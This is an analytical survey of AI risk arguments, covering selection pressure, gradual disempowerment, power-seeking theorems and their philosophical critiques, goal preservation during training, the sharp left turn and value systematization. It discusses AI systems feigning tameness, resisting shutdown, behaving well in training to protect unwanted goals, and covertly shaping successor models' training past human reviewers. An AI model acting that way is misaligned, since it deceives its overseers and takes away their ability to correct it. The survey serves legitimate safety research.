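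An AI that understands how people choose among systems might only pretend to be tame. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would have reason to pretend only if it were already selfish, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain it, each generation of AIs would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against the trait. They know of no good reason to expect this. Their reply counts against the claim that selection creates selfishness, but it doesn't affect Christiano's argument, which starts with influence-seekers that training happens to produce and is about whether anyone could remove them.

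Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AIs "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing power, the competition could well produce dangerous, power-hungry systems. But they doubt that it would last, because intelligent AIs would probably plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would bring self-revision back into the argument, and competition would determine which systems were around to attempt it.

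### Whether competitors can choose freely

AI developers with competitors can't always build the system they would like. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever AIs are most effective against their rivals, even if those AIs are deceptive.

Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that have become safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, regulators set standards, and an accident or attack can ruin a company. The Lockerbie bombing in 1988, for example, exposed security failures at Pan Am that contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers understand its workings less well, but they point out that breeders produced tame animals long before anyone understood genes.

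The comparison with airlines is weaker when the people at risk aren't the customers. Airline passengers have a strong reason to avoid unsafe planes, but a company whose AI cheats other people may be glad to keep it.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) identifies a related problem with relying on mutual benefit. Helpful behaviour survives competition only if the lineage that practises it gains an advantage over the others. Suppose a helpful AI gives up 5% of its growth each round to help people, and they respond by giving every AI more computing power. All the AIs may be better off, but if the helpful one started with half of all use, it would have 23% after 24 rounds. For helpful behaviour to survive, people would have to direct the benefits to the AIs that helped them.

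Competition can also favour a mixture of behaviours. Suppose that in half of years, AI copies that help people double in number and copies that serve themselves halve, while in the other years the reverse happens. A lineage whose copies all behave the same way fluctuates in size but doesn't grow in the long run. A lineage that splits its copies equally between the two behaviours at the start of each year grows by 25% every year, because half the copies double and half halve. Selection here favours a lineage whose members work at cross purposes, though an observer could still describe the lineage as a whole as maximizing its long-run growth.

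### Losing control without a coherent opponent

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if no AI seeks power or suddenly becomes more capable. They think economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, companies and governments have less reason to serve people, and people lose some of their ways to influence companies and governments, such as strikes.

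Competition drives the process. A company that insists on close human oversight may make decisions more slowly than a rival that leaves them to AI. If the two start at equal size and the slower company shrinks by 10% relative to its rival each round, it will have 7% of their combined market after 24 rounds. Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to spread from one area to another, for example if companies that profit from automation use the money to influence governments. They think aligning each AI with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

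*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and others, and finds that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If something interrupted that progress while companies and states still depended on people, the process might stop there.

The gradual disempowerment argument does not require a coherent AI that opposes people. Many systems could push society in the same direction because companies reward them for it, even if the systems shared no goal. Kulveit and colleagues also give the example of Sydney, a personality that spread without being very coherent. Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on this personality in early 2023, becoming emotionally volatile and occasionally hostile. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data for later models. Other companies'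 models, including Llama 3.1 405B, could fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and developers now usually train their products not to behave this way, but the pattern spread because people found it interesting and models could easily reproduce it.

### Which goals competition would favour

Early writers often illustrated the risk with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible, and that a superintelligence need not care about people. But it argues that a paperclip maximizer would be unlikely to win a competition among self-improving agents, which would favour those whose goals involve becoming more intelligent, understanding the world and keeping their options open.

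The argument depends on the resources that pursuing a narrow goal uses up. A paperclip maximizer has to keep translating between its changing understanding of physics and the everyday idea of a paperclip. It must also resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that don't have to do this extra work.

The usual reply is that a paperclip maximizer can also pursue knowledge and power, since it needs both to make paperclips. It could put off making any until it had beaten its rivals. The essay answers that small burdens would still matter in a long competition, but the competition might have to be very long. If keeping track of paperclips slows an AI's growth by 0.1% per round, and it and its rival start equal, the rival needs about 2,300 rounds to reach 91% of the total. A paperclip maximizer with some unrelated advantage could win well before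 then.

The essay says the strongest objection to its argument is that an AI with a narrow goal, such as making paperclips, might win quickly and prevent anyone from competing with it again. It replies that such an AI would still need intelligence to maintain its control, repair itself and manage its descendants. That gives the AI a reason to become more intelligent but no reason to give up paperclips, and without rivals there would be less selection against its goal.

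Other critics thought the essay had misread the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They said the thesis concerns the minds that someone could design, and that nobody expects competition to produce every goal equally often. One commenter doubted that competition would favour intelligence, arguing that ants are very successful and that AI might evolve into huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves using few resources and steal useful mechanisms from one another. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants can adapt.

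The essay lists results that would count against its argument. One is self-modifying systems protecting arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general pursuit of options. Another is agents with rigid, narrow targets regularly beating agents that pursue intelligence. To test for the second result, agents would have to compete for long enough for small differences in growth to show.

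## Goal protection, power-seeking and self-revision in trained systems

Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to gather resources, resist shutdown and protect its goals. He based this on the claim that it would first revise itself into an expected utility maximizer. A system whose goals came from training may never have revised itself, so anyone who expects the same behaviours from it needs another argument.

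### Taking resources from a region the agent ignores

Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, options and continued operation because they are useful for many different goals. An agent can do this without examining its own preferences, as long as it has a goal that extends into the future and can tell what would help achieve it. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means because those means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. He called this general claim the instrumental convergence thesis.

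Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved a version of this for resources. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent distributes its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has put there. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states:

U = U₁(state of region 1) + … + Uₙ(state of region n)

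The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever happens there. Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where people live, and can extract at least as many resources there as it uses to extract them. If those resources would let it achieve more elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from people's region, because a strategy that extracted none would achieve less elsewhere and gain nothing in that region.

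The result also covers an agent that cares a little about people's region. Suppose the most utility it can get elsewhere is 10 without the extra resources and 14 with them. If the difference between the best and worst states of people's region is worth 3 to the agent, it takes the resources, because 14 is more than 10 + 3. If the difference is worth 5, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent takes them.

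In a toy version, every region consists of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, destroying it, to gain a unit of energy, and it can use a unit to flip another bit. Suppose the agent's own region holds four 0s, and people's region holds four bits in a pattern they like. Using only its own region, the agent can get two 1s, since it has to burn two bits to flip the other two. If it burns people's four bits instead, it can flip all four of its own. An agent that cared about people's region would also disturb it, by turning the 0s there into 1s or burning them.

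Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is a perfect maximizer separate from its environment. They expect that a powerful system that only approximates maximization would take the same resources if it could work out how, but their model doesn't show when a real system would be able to work that out.

The proof doesn't depend on where the utility function came from, so it would apply to a trained system that had one. But the proof requires a utility function that values what happens elsewhere enough to outweigh any concern for the region where people live, and training may not produce one like that.

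### Three open doors and a switch

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) take a different approach in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asking what would be best for most goals. They model the environment as a finite set of states, with a reward for each. An optimal policy collects the most total reward, with each reward discounted by a factor γ for every step of delay.

Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently or enter a hall that leads to three rooms, and it can stay in any of the rooms forever. We don't know its reward function, so we draw the reward for each state independently from the same continuous distribution. If the robot maximizes its average reward over the long run, its brief time in the hall doesn't matter, and its best policy is to end up in whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward,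 so avoiding shutdown is best three times in four. With 99 rooms, it would be best 99 times in 100.

The result depends on the robot giving weight to future rewards. If γ is 0, only the next state's reward counts, and that state is either shutdown or the hall. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the robot avoids shutdown only half the time.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions:

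Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

V(s) is the maximum total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. As γ approaches 1, the power of the hall approaches 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

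The rewards don't have to come from any particular distribution. Suppose a robot values shutdown at 9 and the rooms at 5, 3 and 1, so it shuts down. There are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four final states. Shutdown gets the 9 in 6 of them, and the robot avoids shutdown in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions to mean that, for any list of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

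However, optimal policies don't always seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Power is an average over possible goals, so very high values for a few goals can raise it. If an action has values of 10, 4 and 4 under three possible goals, and its alternative has a value of 5 under each, the first action has the higher average but is best for only one goal.

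Turner and colleagues proved results about shutdown and options, but only conjectured that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They said they did not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues pointed out that real systems rarely follow optimal policies and often can't observe everything relevant. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reports that the tendency to seek power doesn't require optimality, only a retargetable decision procedure. Retargetable roughly means that changing the procedure's goal can redirect it towards the larger set of options.

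A more basic difficulty is that training doesn't give a system a randomly chosen goal. Turner later argued that it may not give the system the reward function as its goal either. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses both points. It assumes that the agent learns some reward function of its own, and considers the "training-compatible goals", which are all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

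The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it visited in training. Because training didn't constrain the rewards for these new states, those rewards can be rearranged and the goal will still be compatible with training. If the agent prefers to shut down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state it could keep revisiting would make it carry on instead. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals, counted by their rearrangements, lead the agent to avoid shutdown. When n is 3, this is again three in four.

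In this model the agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other rewards repeatedly, so the repetition matters only if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. If the agent needs three steps to reach a state where it can stay, its discount factor γ has to be above about 0.62.

The most important assumption Krakovna and Kramar list is that training picks at random among the compatible goals. The trading agents described earlier show why this matters. Suppose developers train two systems to accept shutdown in an office, a warehouse and a laboratory, then send both to a hospital. One system has a separate value for shutdown in each place, so its training doesn't affect what it does in the hospital. The other has a single value for complying with shutdown requests, so it will comply there too. Both have training-compatible goals, but the second system's structure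 already determines how it will respond in the hospital.

Their own example also suggests that learned goals follow patterns. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels with a coin at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned the wrong goal, but one that fit its training, where running to the end always led to the coin. To predict whether a trained system will resist shutdown, we need to know how its network generalizes, which we can't learn by counting possible goals.

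### Philosophers' criticisms

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that arguments about AI risk often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

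Each claim is stronger than the one before. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but he argues that the power-seeking theorems support a different one, that an AI would resist shutdown. That explains why people might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try to.

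He also objects to the counting of options. Suppose designers replace the robot's shutdown state with Dreamland, a place it can never leave but where it can move among many harmless states, such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the robot still has three rooms to choose from, its favourite final state is in Dreamland 10 times in 13. If the counting argument is sound, designers can make most AIs harmless by offering them Dreamland. Defenders could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep about equally, but then its rewards aren't independent, and we can no longer predict much about its choice from the number of options.

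Another objection is that the number of rearranged rewards that favour a bad action doesn't show how likely that action is. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more arrangements that favour a crime without making him more likely to commit one. Similarly, a system that learned its values from a lot of suitable training may not be lucky to have them, even if most rearrangements of those values would be terrible.

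These objections don't defeat Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, because it doesn't count options or goals. It assumes that the agent cares too little about the region people occupy, so applying it to trained systems requires an argument that training will produce such an agent. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments show only that training will go wrong to some degree. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. Its answer was no, and it gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand such instructions better than a literal-minded optimizer would, but weaker evidence about what they would do when pursuing a goal over a long task.

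Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini similarly argue in *Artificial Intelligence* that even if power helps with most possible goals, what matters is whether it helps with the goals that future systems will actually have, which depend on their designers and training. They raise the same point against critics such as Gallow, who assumes in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent's desires are randomly selected and finds that this produces only certain biases, such as one towards choices that leave less to chance.

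*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* instead objects that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it takes to "promote" a goal. It considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and finds that neither supports the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea, concluding that power is a convergent goal in a real but limited sense. He considers agents with any ranking of final outcomes. Often we can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. If one option would let it bring about A or B and another would let it bring about C or D, we can't predict its choice. But if an option would let it bring about any outcome, it has no reason to prefer another option, whatever its goals, though it may be indifferent between them.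 The prediction that agents will seek power is therefore most useful for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power.

Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, though he doubts the argument that optimization will make every agent do so. So the case that a trained system will seek power still relies on the system being coherent, at least in choices that affect how much power it has.

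### Protecting goals from training

The original argument for goal preservation was that an agent judges a change of goals by the goals it has now. This argument applies to a trained system only if the system has goals about the future and understands that training could change them. An AI deciding whether to rewrite itself can refuse the change, but a system in training can affect its updates only through its behaviour.

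*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that good behaviour during training could protect a system's goals, even ones its developers don't want. A system with such goals would behave well as long as it expected a penalty for behaving badly. It would then earn high reward, and training would reinforce the goals behind its good behaviour. The policy-gradient formula allows for this because each update depends on the reward minus a baseline, not on the system's reasons for acting. If a system always earns exactly the baseline reward, the updates don't change it.

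Some theoretical work supports expecting agents in general to preserve their goals. Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires even in agents whose desires are randomly selected. But *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has.

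This objection works better against a claim about rationality than against a prediction. Gandhi still opposes murder when someone offers him the pill, so he refuses it if he chooses by the values he has at that moment. Taking it may not be irrational, but it would mean he was choosing in some other way. Researchers have to test trained systems to find out whether they choose as Gandhi does.

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to study whether a model would still behave well after reflecting on its own aims. A capable agent has to notice when a plan isn't working and reconsider it. Suppose an agent is writing a function for a program that it is building to please its user. If the function fails, the agent should reconsider how to build the program. But if it learns to reconsider every level of its plan, it may eventually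 ask why it should please the user. If it would give up that aim on reflection, becoming better at planning could make it misaligned.

They tested whether models step back at the right time by asking them to solve quadratic equations by factoring, and to switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. They interrupted each attempt at intervals to ask whether the model should change its approach. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. The researchers intended to use only equations that don't factor neatly, but two of their printed transcripts contain equations that do, so some of the switches may have been mistakes.

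They also had GPT-3.5-turbo and three versions of GPT-4 choose repeatedly among three levers with different average payouts. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, and none of the models reliably settled on the best lever.

The test closest to Omohundro's prediction used the card game Dominion. The researchers drew 50 random sets of six cards and had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 choose between the cards in each pair. They then looked for circular preferences, showed them to the model, and asked whether to remove them. GPT-4 had far fewer circular preferences and chose to remove them every time, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes chose to keep them.

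This fits the old prediction that a more capable system would repair its preferences when it noticed a flaw. But GPT-4 only said that it wanted the repair, and the researchers didn't check whether its later choices changed. Cards in Dominion are also just a means of winning, so a circular ranking of them is probably a mistake about the game. Agreeing to correct that mistake is very different from giving up something one values for its own sake.

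Lucassen and colleagues suggest two explanations for GPT-4's greater consistency. More advanced models may be approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them, although theorists haven't yet described such a set. Or the models may be becoming resistant to correction, which might not be visible until nearly all the inconsistencies are gone.

Both models in the card test date from 2023. The later preference studies by Mazeika, Wang and their colleagues measured how consistent newer models' choices were but didn't ask the models to revise those choices. Researchers have observed a language model acting to keep its preferences from being retrained.

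### The sharp left turn

Some writers expect training to leave a system with inconsistent goals, and the system to make them coherent later by revising itself.

Nate Soares set out part of this view in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expected that an AI's abilities would at some point start to work far outside its training distribution, which he called the sharp left turn. The AI would then be able to master subjects such as physics and biotechnology without specific training in them, but its good behaviour would not extend as far.

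His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and so produced hunger and sexual desire, which helped them reproduce in their environment. Humans later became able to reason about reproduction in the abstract, but they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented contraception. People became intelligent enough to reach the moon, but they kept pursuing the things they already wanted.

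Soares also gave a reason to expect abilities to spread further than good behaviour. If an AI reasons badly about engineering, its results expose the error whatever it is trying to build, and learning to reason well in one field helps in others. But an AI with the wrong goal can pursue it successfully in every field without the results correcting the goal.

Quintin Pope, who helped develop shard theory, replied in 2023 that evolution is a poor guide to how suddenly AI will improve. Natural selection acted on genes, which pass on very little of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Human abilities grew so quickly, he argued, because culture let people pass on what they learned and build on it across generations. AI developers already train networks directly on huge amounts of accumulated knowledge, so they have no similar untapped source of sudden progress.

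Pope's objection is strongest against the claim that AI capabilities will jump suddenly. An AI could still become more capable gradually and find new ways to satisfy goals that had only coincided with good behaviour in training. His objection would also weaken if AIs that learned as they worked began passing on much more to their successors than training now does.

### Turning many values into a few

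In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo described how an agent might systematize its values by coming to see them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. His main example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral judgements with the single aim of increasing welfare. Scientists do something similar when they replace several narrow laws with one general theory.

Training might teach a model not to lie, to cite its sources and to admit its mistakes. The model might then come to see all three as ways of giving people accurate beliefs, and start to value accurate beliefs instead. In most conversations it would behave as before. But it might now tell a lie if doing so would leave someone with one false belief and ten new true ones, even though the old rule forbids it.

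The model's original values didn't conflict, so no trader could have exploited them. Money-pump arguments therefore don't imply that the model would systematize them. Systematization requires a preference for simplicity, which might come from the way networks store information during training or from the model's own reflection. Because broader values apply in more situations, systematization could also turn modest aims into ones that power would help achieve.

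In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow modern AIs instead of designing them, and that training for useful behaviour will produce a complicated collection of drives that only loosely match what the developers wanted. In one of their examples, natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because it contained energy, and people then invented sucralose, a sweetener with practically none. An AI with similarly indirect drives could satisfy them in ways that have nothing to do with human welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that as the AI becomes able to reflect and change itself, it will resolve the conflicts among its drives and pursue what remains more effectively.

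That argument includes both training selection and self-revision, and doesn't require the AI to be coherent at the start. But the two stages conflict, because an agent that protects its current values has a reason to resist making them more coherent. It would count any change in its behaviour as a loss by those values. Bales raised the same difficulty about an AI with circular preferences. Someone who cares about both honesty and kindness may prefer facing an occasional hard choice to adopting a theory that drops one of them. People often reject a simple moral theory when it recommends something they find terrible, and a trained system might do the same.

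An agent is more likely to tidy its values if they already favour doing so. If two drives keep undoing each other's effects, a compromise may serve both. If the agent wants its values to be simple or well justified, it may accept larger changes. In both cases, the agent may have several ways to resolve each conflict, so we cannot infer the result just from knowing that it will reflect.

Müller and Cannon think that reflection might improve an AI's goals, because a generally intelligent system would look for ethical as well as rational coherence and so might abandon an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues discuss this view and reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination.

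In a 2025 review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected to its comparison with evolution. Developers can try to make a system keep its intended goals in new surroundings, whereas no one was trying to make evolved creatures care about leaving descendants when their surroundings changed. Developers can also choose the training environments, test the system in unfamiliar situations and change what they don't like before releasing it. This is a real advantage, but it helps against a change caused by reflection only if developers can get the system to reflect while they can still correct it.

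### AI work on successor models

An AI can affect its successors' goals without rewriting itself. Companies now use models to write code, design experiments, produce training data and grade other models' answers. A model that does this work has tendencies from its own training, and its choices help determine how the next model is trained. This makes it one of Omohundro's shapers, alongside the people who use it.

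How much of this work a model does is a poor guide to how much it affects a successor's goals. Suppose a model does 20 of a project's 100 equal-sized tasks. If 19 of them involve making the code faster and one involves deciding which answers to reward, that one could affect the next model's goals more than the other 19 combined.

A model can influence its successor unintentionally. For example, if it grades answers and scores flattering ones slightly higher, its grades may help train a more flattering model. This is still training selection, because the model has no plan for its successor. It becomes self-revision if the model deliberately chooses data or rewards so that the next model will share its aims.

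Salib argued that an AI that can't reliably pass on its goals has a reason not to build a more capable successor. But a model that works for a company usually doesn't decide whether the company builds one. Suppose the next model has a 20% chance of sharing the current model's goals if the current model does nothing, and a 30% chance if it influences the training. A 30% chance might be too low to justify building a successor. But if the company will build one anyway, 30% is better than 20%, so a model whose goals extend past its own replacement would have a reason to influence the training.

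Human supervision makes it harder for a model to influence its successor, but it has to be very reliable to catch every attempt. If a model made 20 attempts and reviewers had an independent 90% chance of catching each one, they would catch all 20 only about 12% of the time. They may not need to, because they would almost certainly catch at least one, and that could lead them to examine the rest. Small biases that the model doesn't intend would be harder to recognize, since each might look like an ordinary judgement about what makes a good answer.

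Lucassen and colleagues wanted to know whether an AI's alignment has to survive its own reflection before people can safely delegate research to it. That depends partly on whether the work requires the AI to consider what a successor should value. Making training code run faster rarely requires this, but helping to write the next model's objectives does. The conclusions the AI reaches could then affect the next model even if the AI's own parameters never change.
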